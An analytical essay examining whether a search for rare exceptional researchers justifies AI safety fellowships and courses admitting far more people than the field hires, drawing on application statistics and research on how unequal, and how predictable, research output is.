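# Searching for exceptional researchers as a reason for oversized AI safety recruitment

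## The argument and the recruitment it defends

AI safety is technical research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Universities teach little of it, and many newcomers instead enter through short courses, fellowships and open hiring rounds. Far more people start on this path than find paid work in the field.

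One defence of recruiting on this scale is that researchers contribute very unequally. If a handful of people will do most of the work that matters, a very wide search that finds a few of them may be worthwhile, even if most participants never get a job in the field.

### From introductory course to job

The usual first step is a course. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge, put 400 people through its first AI safety course in 2022 and had trained more than 10,000 by 2026. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

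The next stage is a first supervised research project, such as those SPAR, a remote mentorship programme, offers. Full-time fellowships are the stage above that. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a grid that sorts programmes by how ready applicants should be. The grid puts SPAR in the middle and MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and Astra at the top, though the post describes these placements as rough.

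A fellowship resembles a paid research apprenticeship. The best-known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), in Berkeley and London. Its autumn 2026 round offers ten weeks with a research mentor, a $5,000 monthly stipend, an $8,000 monthly computing budget, and housing, meals and travel. Pivotal Research runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. Each fellow meets every week with a mentor and with a research manager who helps with project scope and career plans. Most leave with a paper or a policy brief, and Pivotal funds strong projects for up to six more months.

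In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that to get hired, people need a finished piece of work with their name on it, enough technical skill, and references from people whom employers trust. A mentor can supply a reference, which is one reason seats (funded places in a fellowship, or jobs) are scarce. MATS has generally not taken fellows without a mentor, so the number of senior researchers willing to supervise limits how many people it can admit.

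### Applicants and seats

MATS (2026) reported in an analysis of its own selection process that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round. Each applicant chose research tracks and took a short test that a language model graded. MATS then used a language model to score the materials of those who passed and sent about the top 600 to the last stage, where applicants chose particular research groups and the groups ranked them. About 120 people got offers, which is 5.5% of all applicants and 20% of those who reached the last stage. About 63 more went on a waiting list.

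Other programmes are even harder to get into. Pivotal puts its usual acceptance rate at about 3% and that of similar programmes at 1 to 5%. At 3%, 25 places would mean about 800 applicants. Kidd recalled a rate of about 2% for Anthropic's fellowship.

Adding these totals together would count some people more than once. MATS counted each person once within the summer round, but some of them had also applied in earlier rounds, and many presumably appear in other programmes' totals too. Kidd encourages applicants to try other programmes as well, and names Pivotal, ERA, PIBBSS, LASR Labs, SPAR, ARENA and Astra. Suppose five fellowships with 40 seats each all draw the same 1,000 people. Each fellowship would report an acceptance rate of 4%, and their totals would add up to 5,000 applicants. But there would be 200 seats for 1,000 people, so if nobody took two, one person in five would get in. Adding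 up seats can also count people more than once, since one person can go through several programmes in turn. Pivotal, for example, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni went next.

Growth rates are better evidence of an imbalance. Kidd said that applications to MATS grow by 40–70% a year, while the field grows by about 25%. If applications grow by half each year and the field by a quarter, the number of applicants per existing job in the field doubles in a little under four years. Applications are an imperfect measure of how many people seriously want to enter the field, because a programme can raise them by advertising, as Kidd suspects BlueDot has done. He tentatively attributed the gap to employers' high hiring bar and perhaps a shortage of people founding new organisations.

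### Five premises

The case for keeping the intake wide in spite of these odds has five premises.

1. **Output is very unequal.** It has a heavy tail: a few researchers produce many times what the typical one does, and account for a large share of the total.
2. **A larger pool contains better people.** The pool is everyone from whom a programme or employer chooses. The more people in it, the better its best members are likely to be.
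3. **Selectors can recognise them.** Somebody can tell the exceptional people from the rest, on the application or during a programme, early enough to act on it.
4. **The field can use them.** There are mentors, managers and money to put them to work, and they achieve more there than they would have achieved elsewhere.
5. **The gain exceeds what the rest lose.** The rest are the other entrants, meaning everyone who spent time or money trying to get in, whether or not a programme admitted them. The fields that those people left, or never joined, lose something too.

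All five premises have to hold, and each holds only to some degree. The gain is roughly the extra output of the best people in the larger pool, multiplied by the share of it that selectors catch and the share of that which the field puts to use. Suppose the extra output is worth ten units. If selectors catch 40% of it and the field can use half of what they catch, the gain is two units, and only those two can offset the losses in the last premise. Recruiting widely can therefore be a mistake even if researchers are as unequal as the argument claims.

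### More applicants, or more trainees

"Recruit more people" can mean that more people should apply for a fixed number of seats. Pivotal acts on this when it tells readers that a 3% acceptance rate should not be the main factor in their decision, and when it pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. Each extra applicant spends time applying. Pivotal's main form takes most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose. MATS estimates one to two hours for its own form, though one of its mentors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, sets a ten-hour research task. The seats fill either way, so the benefit is how much better the person chosen from the larger pool is than the person who would otherwise have had the seat. The number of newcomers the field can absorb hardly matters.

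The same phrase can also mean that programmes should train more people than employers will hire. Each extra trainee spends months in the programme and, at MATS's autumn rates, costs up to about $30,000 in stipend and computing, before housing, meals and staff. This could be justified if the training itself shows who is exceptional. MATS came close to this argument in 2023, when it answered critics who accused such programmes of producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. It replied in part that two months are sometimes too short to tell which researchers are truly promising, and that it had added a four-month extension for this reason.

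Evidence for one of these claims can weaken the other. If application forms reliably identified the best people, attracting many applicants would be valuable and there would be little reason to train a surplus. The case for a surplus is stronger if only months of work reveal who is exceptional, but extra applicants then add much less. MATS found that application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. This gives some support to training a surplus, although a mentor's rating is an imperfect measure of how a research career will go.

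### Outliers and hits

Ben Kuhn, who hired engineers for the company Wave, gives the clearest popular statement of the statistical half of the argument in his essay *Searching for outliers* (2022). His examples are blog posts, start-ups, hires and romantic partners. Of roughly 150 posts he wrote as a student, two reached the front page of Hacker News, about five more found some readers as a result, and the rest were forgettable. In November 2021, the five most valuable companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator made up about 65% of the total value of all 3,200 it had funded.

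Kuhn draws two rules from this pattern. The first is to take many samples, because each one is another chance at an outlier, and most people spend too long polishing the sample they have. The second is to filter for "maybe amazing" rather than "probably good". The traits that mark a possible outlier often differ from those of a solid candidate, so a filter that gets better at finding solid candidates may find no more outliers, or even fewer. Many companies let any interviewer veto a hire. Kuhn thinks this selects well-rounded people, while many of the outliers he knows have a serious weakness that they have learned to work around.

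The rule is hard to apply. In a LessWrong discussion of Kuhn's essay, one reader suggested that "maybe amazing" amounts to a preference for variance, so that between two candidates who look equally good on average, the selector takes the less predictable one. Another asked which filters can separate a candidate at the 95th percentile from one at the 99.9th. The user gwern gave the example of apple breeders, who take one bite from each new variety and throw it away unless it is superb. A breeder who discards a great apple by bad luck loses little, because another seedling is easy to get. Fellowships with thousands of applicants also lose little by rejecting a great one, but applicants, unlike seedlings, give something up to be evaluated.

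The other half of the argument comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, explained why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he ranked them equal. He suspected that most of the best philanthropy is risky and that, as in venture capital, a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His main example was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research behind the Green Revolution. Karnofsky conceded that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, because nobody has a good count of the failures.

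The argument about recruitment applies the same reasoning to people instead of grants. A cohort of twenty fellows who each add one unit of useful work is worth the same as one in which a single fellow adds twenty and the rest add nothing. But a funder whose grant fails loses money it chose to risk, whereas much of the loss from a failed fellowship falls on the fellow, who may have judged the odds differently or never known them. Kuhn's searcher likewise spends his own evenings and interview hours on the search. Neither framework obviously accounts for losses to the people being sampled, so the last of the five premises needs its own argument.

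### Who gives this reason in AI safety

Few people who run or fund these programmes make the argument openly. The plainest statement is in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It describes talent as often heavy-tailed, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers, and concludes that the field benefits disproportionately from them. Even there it is a supporting point, made after the claim that AI safety needs more people across the board.

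Parts of the argument appear elsewhere. MATS advertises for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. In its analysis of the 2026 round, MATS found that mentors' ratings of fellows had barely changed over four earlier cohorts, and concluded that the quality of the applicant pool limits the result more than the scoring method does. This is close to the premise about larger pools, though it concerns the average fellow. Kidd regrets that there is no way to find the best people without taking up a lot of their time, and he says there will always be jobs in AI safety for the best people. None of these sources combines these points into a case for accepting that most entrants will fail, so the argument is best treated as an implicit one, reconstructed from what would make the present scale of recruitment sensible.

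Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and MATS and BlueDot are among its biggest grantees. When Asya Bergal, who works on that team, defended its record in Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), she relied on the multiplier effect rather than the search for exceptional researchers. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life has nearly doubled their own impact. This argument works without a heavy tail, provided that recruits are about as good as the recruiter and programmes really do change careers.

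As evidence for the second condition, Bergal cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of 329 respondents named a programme or organisation her team funded among the four main influences on their careers. The respondents were already doing such work or fairly likely to do it. The survey is therefore decent evidence of how successful entrants got there, but no evidence of how many others tried and did not succeed.

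Kidd's account of MATS is likewise mostly about training. Hiring managers tell him that they have money and vacancies but that candidates fall below their bar, and he describes the programme's purpose as getting people up to it. On this view, the programme exists to improve the typical fellow, and a fellow who never finds work in the field is a disappointment. In a programme run purely as a search, such outcomes would be expected. A training programme should stop growing once an additional fellow would neither get hired nor do useful work elsewhere, but a search could reasonably grow past that point, as long as the chance of finding one more outlier justified the resources spent on everyone else. The figures that programmes choose to publish fit the training rationale. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates land what it calls impactful roles within six months, and Kidd quotes the share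 of MATS alumni in permanent jobs rather than the output of the best five.

Kidd describes exceptional people such as Nanda and Chris Olah as "prodigies" and says the programme's main job with them is to get out of their way. This is a problem for the search argument, because people who need so little from a fellowship might well have reached the field without one. The programme would then deserve credit for only a small part of their later work.

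## How unequal research output is, and how much of that could be predicted

The first premise of the search argument is that research output has a heavy tail. A few exceptional researchers are not enough to establish this, because in a group of 1,000 people, someone who produces ten times the average still contributes only 1% of the output. Recruiters also need to know how much of the difference in output they could have predicted. A lottery winner ends up far richer than the other players, but nobody could have identified the winner in advance by searching harder.

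### Light and heavy tails

Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd wrote the 2021 literature review *How much does performance differ between people?* partly to inform recruitment in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution, where each equal step up in size removes the same proportion of the remaining cases. Wealth is heavy-tailed, while height is light-tailed. To illustrate the difference, they imagine people entering a room one at a time. Each new tallest person is usually only slightly taller than the last, but the first billionaire may own more than everyone else in the room combined.

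Light tails usually arise when many small, independent causes add up. Few people are lucky or unlucky in nearly all of them, so results form a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most of them near the average.

Heavy tails can arise when causes multiply. Shockley (1957), cited by Daniel and Todd, speculated that publishing a paper takes eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting with revisions. A scientist who is 20% better than a colleague at all eight would publish 4.3 times as many papers if the advantages multiply, but only 20% more if they average out. Multiplying many independent factors often produces a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve.

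Success can also lead to more success. A well-known researcher attracts money, good students and collaborators, whose work makes her better known still. Social scientists call this the Matthew effect. When the feedback is strong, it can lead to a power law, in which the same inequality repeats at every level. If the top 20% of people hold 80% of the total, the top 20% of that group hold 80% of the group's share, and so on, so the top 1% hold about 53% of the total.

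Multiplying traits together does not by itself make output very unequal. When the review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader calculated what happens if output is the product of two traits that each vary as much as IQ scores do. The top 1% would produce only 1.6% of the total, against 1% if everyone were equal. The same reader showed that in a log-normal distribution the top 1% can hold anything from barely more than 1% of the total to nearly 10% or more, depending on the spread. He would have preferred to drop the term "heavy-tailed", because people hear it as a claim that a few top performers dominate. Daniel and Todd themselves advise against treating heavy-tailedness as a yes-or-no property and recommend asking what share the top 1% hold.

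### From under 2% to over 80%

That share varies greatly. The table gives some of Daniel and Todd's figures for ex post performance, meaning what people turned out to achieve. The last column compares the person at the 99th percentile with the median.

| What was measured | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 13% (recalculated) | 1.5% (recalculated) | 1.4 |
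| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 16% (recalculated) | 1.8% (recalculated) | 1.7 |
| Papers by physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Citations to the same physicists | 34% | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% | 19 |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, split among co-authors | 51% | 26% | 16 |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction list, among authors with at least six | 68% | 46% | 26 |
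| Founders' equity in Y Combinator companies | – | over 80% | – |

The review attributes 3.0% of mail carriers' output and 3.7% of cooks' output to the top 1% of workers, which cannot be right. By its own numbers, a cook at the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times as much as the median cook, and a one-in-10,000 cook only 2.2 times as much. If the top 1% of cooks each produce about twice the average, together they supply about 2% of the output, not 3.7%. The bell curves behind the review's figures imply shares half as large, and the table uses those. The error matters because Daniel and Todd compare the cooks' 3.7% with the physicists' 4.0% to argue that light and heavy tails can be almost indistinguishable in practice. With the corrected figure, the physicists' share is more than twice the cooks'.

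The physicists are the closest match for a search among researchers. The top 1% received about 7% of the citations, and in the model Daniel and Todd used, a one-in-10,000 physicist is at 25 times the median. This supports the claim that some researchers do many times as much as the typical one, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a handful do most of the work, since two-thirds of the citations went to people outside the top 10%.

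Measured inequality also depends on who is counted. Daniel and Todd noticed that tails tend to be heavier in more selective groups, perhaps because success has had longer to compound there. Including people who leave research also makes the tail heavier. Suppose one entrant in five has a long career like those of the physicists, and the rest publish nothing. The top 1% of entrants are then the top 5% of those who stayed. They hold about 22% of all citations, compared with 7% for the top 1% of those who stayed, though no researcher has become any better. Admitting more people who never find work would raise the top 1%'s share further. High inequality among entrants is therefore a poor reason for a large intake, since a large intake can itself produce that inequality.

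### The power-law claim

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued in *The Best and the Rest* that performance at work follows a power law, rather than the bell curve organisational psychologists had long assumed. Their 198 samples covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The largest of their five studies counted the articles that 490,185 researchers in 54 disciplines had published in their discipline's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009.

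The power law fitted better than the bell curve in every discipline. In agriculture, for example, a bell curve with the observed average and spread would predict about 35 authors with ten or more articles, but there were 460. The paper concluded that theories of hiring, training and pay based on the bell curve needed revisiting.

O'Boyle and Aguinis's test was weaker than the huge gap in fit suggests. Their sample contained only people with at least one article, and the average in agriculture was 1.9 articles. A bell curve fitted to the agriculture figures puts more than a fifth of researchers below zero articles, so almost any lopsided distribution would have fitted better. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only the bell curve and the power law. Other psychologists agreed that their field had neglected the question but warned against applying power-law methods to data that do not suit them. As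 Daniel and Todd recount, Clauset and colleagues had shown in 2009 how easy this mistake is. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that earlier papers had attributed to power laws. They ruled out a power law in seven, and in all but one of the rest another distribution fitted about as well.

A separate objection concerns what O'Boyle and Aguinis counted as performance, which included career points in the American professional basketball league. mathbabe's *if you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015), a blog post about their paper, points out that a player who is only slightly better than his teammates gets more time on court and therefore scores many more points. Beck and colleagues looked at points per minute instead and found a light tail. Similarly, a scientist with a laboratory, a secure job and ten doctoral students can publish far more than an equally able one without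 them.

Aguinis later moved away from the power law. In 2017 Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions on 229 samples of individual output. They judged that exponential-type tails were the likely dominant shape in 75% of the samples. In a plain exponential distribution, the top 1% hold 5.6% of the total and the 99th percentile is 6.6 times the median, which is close to the physicists' citations. The search argument would be far stronger if output followed a power law in which a few people produced half of the total, as in the 80/20 case, than it is with these tails.

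More recent work on research funding also found a moderate tail. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), studied American academics' totals of federal research grants, alongside the records of wartime fighter pilots and Olympic medallists. Among 1,323 computer scientists the median total was 8 and the highest 79, and among 524 biologists the median was 16 and the highest 213. A log-normal distribution best described both upper tails, and a power law failed the paper's test. Within each domain, the tail's shape changed with circumstances. For example, it grew thinner when research funding temporarily became more plentiful and less selective. Some of the inequality in a research field therefore depends on how its funders distribute money.

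The two teams infer different causes of inequality from the same curve. Joo and colleagues attribute log-normal output to positive feedback, in which past success brings ever larger gains. Zhukov and colleagues take it as a sign of fairly open competition, where skill accumulates over many attempts. Since the curve fits both explanations, it can't show how much of a star's output was due to the star.

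### Differences seen in advance

For recruiters the relevant quantity is ex ante performance, meaning what the best information available beforehand would have predicted. It can be much more equal than what people go on to achieve. Daniel and Todd prove this with a simple model. Let a person's performance be Y = X × L, where X is a trait that selectors can measure, such as intelligence, and L is luck, which is independent of it. The best prediction for someone with trait X is

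E[Y | X] = X × E[L].

Average luck, E[L], is the same for everyone, so predicted performance is exactly as unequal as X. If X follows a bell curve, so do the predictions, even if luck is so uneven that a few people end up with most of the output. Selectors could therefore identify the outliers only if the trait or combination of traits they measure is very unequal, as well as correlated with success.

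Daniel and Todd nevertheless guess that ex ante performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work. Performance there probably depends on many factors that multiply together, and selectors can measure some of them. If they can measure many, the product of those factors is unequal before luck plays any part. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, give some direct support. In a study by Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) that the review cites, each extra point out of 42 was associated with 4.5% more citations in later mathematical careers. At that rate, the citations of two contestants 20 points apart would differ on average by a factor of about 2.4. That gap is substantial so early on, but much smaller than the gaps among mathematicians' eventual records.

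The review also cites a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. But this result counts only whether an invention succeeded, not by how much, so it does not show that the raters could identify the few very large successes.

Daniel and Todd say that their guess rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed, and that the work left them slightly less confident in it. In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of the findings for 80,000 Hours, Todd expects predictable differences to be heavy-tailed in some important fields, but usually less so than past results suggest. He adds that anyone unsure whether a tail is light or heavy should guess heavy, because a mixture of the two is heavy. But according to the review, the mixture lies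 between the two for the top 1%, and is closer to the light case the less likely one thinks the heavy tail is.

### Skill and luck in scientific careers

The best evidence on how much of a scientist's success is personal comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. The first paper is as likely to be the best as the last. This suggested a model with a constant personal factor and fresh luck for every paper:

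citations to a paper = Q × p.

Each scientist has a Q that stays fixed throughout their career, while p is drawn anew for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist's total also depends on N, the number of papers. The model treats all three as log-normal and was fitted to the careers of 2,887 physicists, counting each paper's citations over its first ten years. A simpler version in which every scientist had the same Q did not fit the data.

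Luck varied more than either the number of papers or Q. Using the fitted values, Daniel and Todd calculated that a paper at the 99th percentile of luck receives 9.4 times the citations of one with median luck. The 99th-percentile scientist has 3.8 times the median number of papers and 2.9 times the median Q. The number of citations a single paper receives therefore depends mostly on luck, but over a long career the luck largely averages out. These figures suggest that a scientist's extraordinary citation total is at least as likely to come from the number of papers as from their average quality (Q), because the two are multiplied together and the number of papers varies more. Daniel and Todd, however, conclude that total citations differ mainly because of Q.

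These spreads limit how much a perfect selector could gain. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the 1% of physicists with the highest Q would receive 3.1% of all citations, about three times the average share. A selector who also knew how many papers each person would write could pick a 1% who receive between 5% and 6% of all citations, at most about six times the average career physicist's share.

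In practice, selectors know much less, and they learn it late. If the model is right, the citations to a single paper explain about 18% of the variation between scientists in the logarithm of Q, five papers explain about half, and twenty explain about four-fifths. But each citation count takes ten years to mature, so an estimate based on a scientist's first six years of publishing is available only sixteen years into the career. Sinatra and colleagues' estimates from early papers predicted Nobel Prize winners better than total citations did, and they became markedly more accurate as the record grew from six years to fifteen. The number of papers alone predicted winners barely better than chance.

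The forecasts were also less reliable than the model implied. From each scientist's first 20 papers, the model predicted their h-index, the largest number h for which the person has h papers with at least h citations each. For about 40% of those who went on to write more than 70 papers, the prediction missed by more than two standard deviations. Random error would produce misses that large about 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues later found that scientists' best work clusters in hot streaks that begin at unpredictable moments, which is one reason why a constant Q may be too simple.

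All of the physicists had published for at least twenty years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. The model therefore doesn't cover people who left early, and most fellowship applicants have not yet published enough for anyone to estimate their Q. Selectors would have to estimate it from other signs, such as work tests and references.

### What citations measure

Q is whatever stays constant in a scientist's citation rate, which Sinatra and colleagues interpret as individual ability. Working in a large or fashionable field also raises Q, because more people are writing papers that could cite each one, as does having a famous supervisor or a well-connected department. A physicist who stayed in a crowded field for thirty years would have a high and stable Q even with ordinary talent.

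Reputation also affects citations. Researchers often cite the paper that everyone else cites, even when another is nearly as good. One reader of the review compared the literature to a winner-take-most market, in which a slightly better paper or a better-known author can receive far more citations. Team size also distorts article counts. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit for each article, so someone who wrote ten articles in teams of ten counts the same as someone who wrote ten alone. The *Nature* figures in the table divide the credit equally among co-authors, but this still doesn't show how much each one contributed.

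Another reader pointed out that the best scientist gets most of the credit, even though the second-best may produce work that is almost as good and that the best one then uses. Funding someone who has 1,000 more citations therefore does not necessarily add 1,000 citations' worth of knowledge. Daniel replied that a movement concerned with consequences should care about effects on the world, whether they come from talent, resources or luck. His reply holds when the successful person causes the extra benefit, but not when success only moves credit from one researcher to another, because the field then gains nothing. Citation counts cannot distinguish the two cases, and they probably overstate what a star adds.

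Citations could also miss part of the difference between researchers. Daniel and Todd leave open whether early-stage fields without established methods, perhaps including parts of AI safety, have a threshold that researchers must pass before their work has any effect. If so, two people with similar citation records might differ enormously in the value of their work. Progress might instead depend on many competent people each supplying a necessary piece.

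### Output within AI safety

None of these studies measures AI safety researchers as a group. The closest figure in the review comes from a 2019 survey of effective altruists, in which the top 1% of respondents gave 57% of the money donated. Donations depend heavily on income and wealth, so this is a poor guide to how unequal research output is. Lists of admired researchers, such as Kidd's "prodigies", do not help either, because every field has some people at the top, however equal or unequal its output.

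The evidence from fellowships hides large differences because of how it is measured. MATS, for instance, compares its cohorts by mentors' ratings of fellows. Daniel and Todd illustrate the problem with films. Viewers rate films from 1 to 10, so no film can score a hundred times as high as another, although one can easily earn a hundred times as much at the box office. Similarly, a cohort with one extraordinary fellow could have almost the same average rating as a cohort without one.

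Papers and citations would be more informative, but the numbers are small. MATS made offers to roughly 120 people for summer 2026. If their eventual output were as unequal as the physicists' citations, the best person would produce between about 4 and 10 times the average in eight out of ten such cohorts. If output followed an exponential distribution instead, the range would be about 4 to 7, so a cohort whose best member produced six times the average would fit either assumption. But a one-in-10,000 researcher would produce 25 times as much as the median researcher under the first assumption and 13 times as much under the second, and the case for a very wide search depends on people that rare. Daniel and Todd make the same point about effective altruism, whose 1,000 to 10,000 members are too few to show what a one-in-a-million member would do.

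BlueDot ran its first AI safety course in 2022, so ten-year citation counts for its graduates' work since then will not exist until the 2030s. Earlier counts would favour people who published first or joined a topic as it became fashionable.

Counting the organisations that people found would avoid some of these problems but create others. Most researchers never found one, so if 5% do, that 5% account for all the organisations by definition. The value of those organisations might be very unequal, as it is among Y Combinator's companies, but nobody can value a safety organisation the way investors value a start-up. A safety organisation can also do harm. Daniel and Todd could not answer whether harm is heavy-tailed, because most measures of performance, including citations, cannot fall below zero. An influential researcher who leads a young field in the wrong direction would look exceptional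 on those measures.

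## What a larger pool of applicants adds

The second premise of the search argument is that a larger pool contains better people. This is bound to be true on average. How much better they are depends on how many people already apply for each seat and on the tail of the distribution. The calculations below assume for now that selectors always recognise the best applicants, so every gain is an upper limit.

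### The best k of n

Suppose n people apply for k seats and selectors choose the best k. The cut-off is the quality of the best person they reject. A proof in *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) uses the fact that, given the cut-off, the k people above it behave like k independent draws from the part of the distribution above that level. The average quality of those chosen is therefore the cut-off plus the average margin above it.

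In an exponential distribution with mean m, the average margin above any level is always m, however high the level. The cut-off is also easy to find. The worst of n applicants has an expected quality of m/n, the next is m/(n − 1) better, the one after that m/(n − 2) better, and so on, as a derivation in *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics* (2020) shows. Adding these steps up to the best rejected applicant gives m(H_n − H_k), where H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Then

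average quality of those chosen = m(1 + H_n − H_k).

H_n − H_k is almost exactly the natural logarithm of n/k, so the result depends on the number of applicants per seat and hardly at all on the size of the programme.

A power law has an exponent, a, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. When a is 2, a quarter as many people exceed any given level when the level doubles; when a is 3, an eighth as many do. Here the margin grows with the cut-off, because the people above any level average a/(a − 1) times that level. If the whole pool follows the power law,

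average quality of those chosen ≈ m(n/k)^(1/a).

If only the upper tail follows it, the starting value is different, but the average still grows as n to the power 1/a.

### Doubling the pool from 2,200 to 4,400

The summer 2026 round at MATS had about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers. If twice as many people had applied, then with an exponential tail the cut-off would rise from 2.9 to 3.6 times the pool's average, and the average fellow would improve by about 18%, from 3.9 to 4.6 times the pool's average.

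If the newcomers are like the earlier applicants, about 60 of them take seats in the cohort of 120, each replacing someone a little weaker. The other 2,140 don't affect who is chosen. The cohort's total output rises by as much as if the programme had admitted 21 more fellows of the old standard.

Each additional applicant adds less than the one before. One more person raises the cohort's total by about km/n, which is 0.055m at 2,200 applicants and half that at 4,400. Each doubling of the pool adds the same 0.69m per seat but requires twice as many new applicants as the previous doubling.

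The table repeats the exercise for other distributions, including two from the evidence on unequal output: the bell curve for cooks' output and the log-normal distribution for physicists' citations. Quality is measured in multiples of the pool's average.

| Distribution of quality | 120 chosen from 2,200 | 120 chosen from 4,400 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, as unequal as cooks' output | 1.6 | 1.7 | 5% |
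| Exponential | 3.9 | 4.6 | 18% |
| Power law, a = 3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 26% |
| Log-normal, as unequal as physicists' citations | 4.2 | 5.3 | 26% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 41% |
| Power law in which 20% of people hold 80% (a = 1.16) | 12 | 22 | 82% |

The gain per seat is the same under the power law with a = 3 as under the exponential, 0.69 times the pool's average, although the percentage gain is larger under the power law. The power law is less unequal at this scale, because its top 1% hold 4.6% of the total, against 5.6% in the exponential. An extra applicant adds more under the power law only when there are more than 27 applicants per seat, or 3,240 applicants in this example. So a heavy tail makes a wider search more valuable only if it is heavy enough to matter among the few thousand people who might apply.

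The physicists' row is the most relevant for research, but it probably overstates the gain, because citations depend partly on luck that selectors could not foresee. A selector who knew only each physicist's Q (the stable personal factor in Sinatra and colleagues' model) and how many papers they would write would gain about 22% from the doubling. In the last row, nearly half of the cohort's expected output comes from its single best member, so most cohorts would fall well short of the average and a few would far exceed it.

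In *Sampling with Costs*, Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015) analyse the search to fill a single vacancy, with an academic hiring committee as their example. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten candidates is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above average and the best of 70 only 2.38. They describe such slow growth as typical, and power laws as the exception. Kuhn suggests that most people stop searching too early because they cannot see what they are missing. In romantic partnerships, he thinks, the step from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile is probably as large as the step from the 90th to the 99th. Each such step takes ten times as many candidates. An exponential tail produces equal steps, while in a power law with a = 2 each step would be about three times the last.

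### Who the extra applicants are

All of these figures assume that the newcomers come from the same distribution as the people who would have applied anyway. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) questions this assumption but leaves open whether newcomers would be stronger or weaker. The people best suited to a job may apply first, in which case those who need persuading are weaker. But the best candidates may also be busy elsewhere or underrate themselves, and 80,000 Hours says it has often had to encourage them strongly to apply.

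The newcomers' average quality matters more than the shape of the tail. Suppose quality is exponential in both groups, but the 2,200 newcomers are on average half as good as the original applicants. Only about six of them win seats, and the total rises by less than 1%, instead of the 18% expected from equally good newcomers. If recruiters instead find 100 people from a group that is on average twice as good as the original applicants, about 21 of them win seats, and the total rises by more than half of that 18%. A short list of well-chosen invitations could therefore raise the total much more than an advertising campaign that doubles the number of applications.

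Applicants may also differ less from one another than the general population does. 80,000 Hours notes that people who would be very bad at a job seldom consider it, while the most talented may be looking for something more senior. If both effects are strong, the top applicants will be closer in ability than a distribution for the whole population implies. MATS tracks its applicants' education and enrolment status across cohorts, and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts* reports that changes in who applies partly explain changes in how its fellows do. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume the next 2,000 applicants will be like the last 2,000.

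The calculation also treats the 120 seats as interchangeable, although MATS matches its fellows with about 100 mentors, who need different skills. This assumption makes little difference. If each seat had a separate contest with 18 applicants, the average person chosen from an exponential pool would be 3.5 times as good as the average applicant, compared with 3.9 times in a single large contest. Doubling every contest to 36 applicants would still add about 0.68m per seat.

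### The applicant and the person displaced

When the number of seats is fixed, each person who gets one displaces someone else. Their counterfactual contribution is how much more they contribute than the best applicant who missed out would have. Applicants who don't know how they compare with the others can estimate the value of applying by multiplying their chance of being chosen by this difference. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to people considering a career change.

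In the example, one applicant in 18 gets a seat. With an exponential tail, the average person chosen is 3.9 times as good as the average applicant, and the person they displace is 2.9 times as good. The gap between them is m, however many people apply. The average successful applicant would therefore overstate their contribution nearly fourfold if they claimed credit for everything they do in the seat. With a power law, the gap is 1/a of what the average chosen person produces, so the overstatement is threefold when a = 3 and twofold when a = 2. The absolute gap also grows with the pool. When a = 2, doubling the number of applicants raises it from 2.1 to 3.0 times the pool's average.

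The post takes this to mean that, with a heavy enough tail, winning a seat in a very crowded contest is a strong sign of being exceptional. That is true for someone who knows nothing about their own ability. But the average winner is better in a larger pool because different people win, and no individual improves because more people applied. With an exponential tail, a researcher six times as good as the average applicant contributes 3.1m more than the person they displace when 2,200 people apply, but only 2.4m more when 4,400 do. Whatever the shape of the tail, a larger pool reduces the difference any particular person makes, because the person they displace is better.

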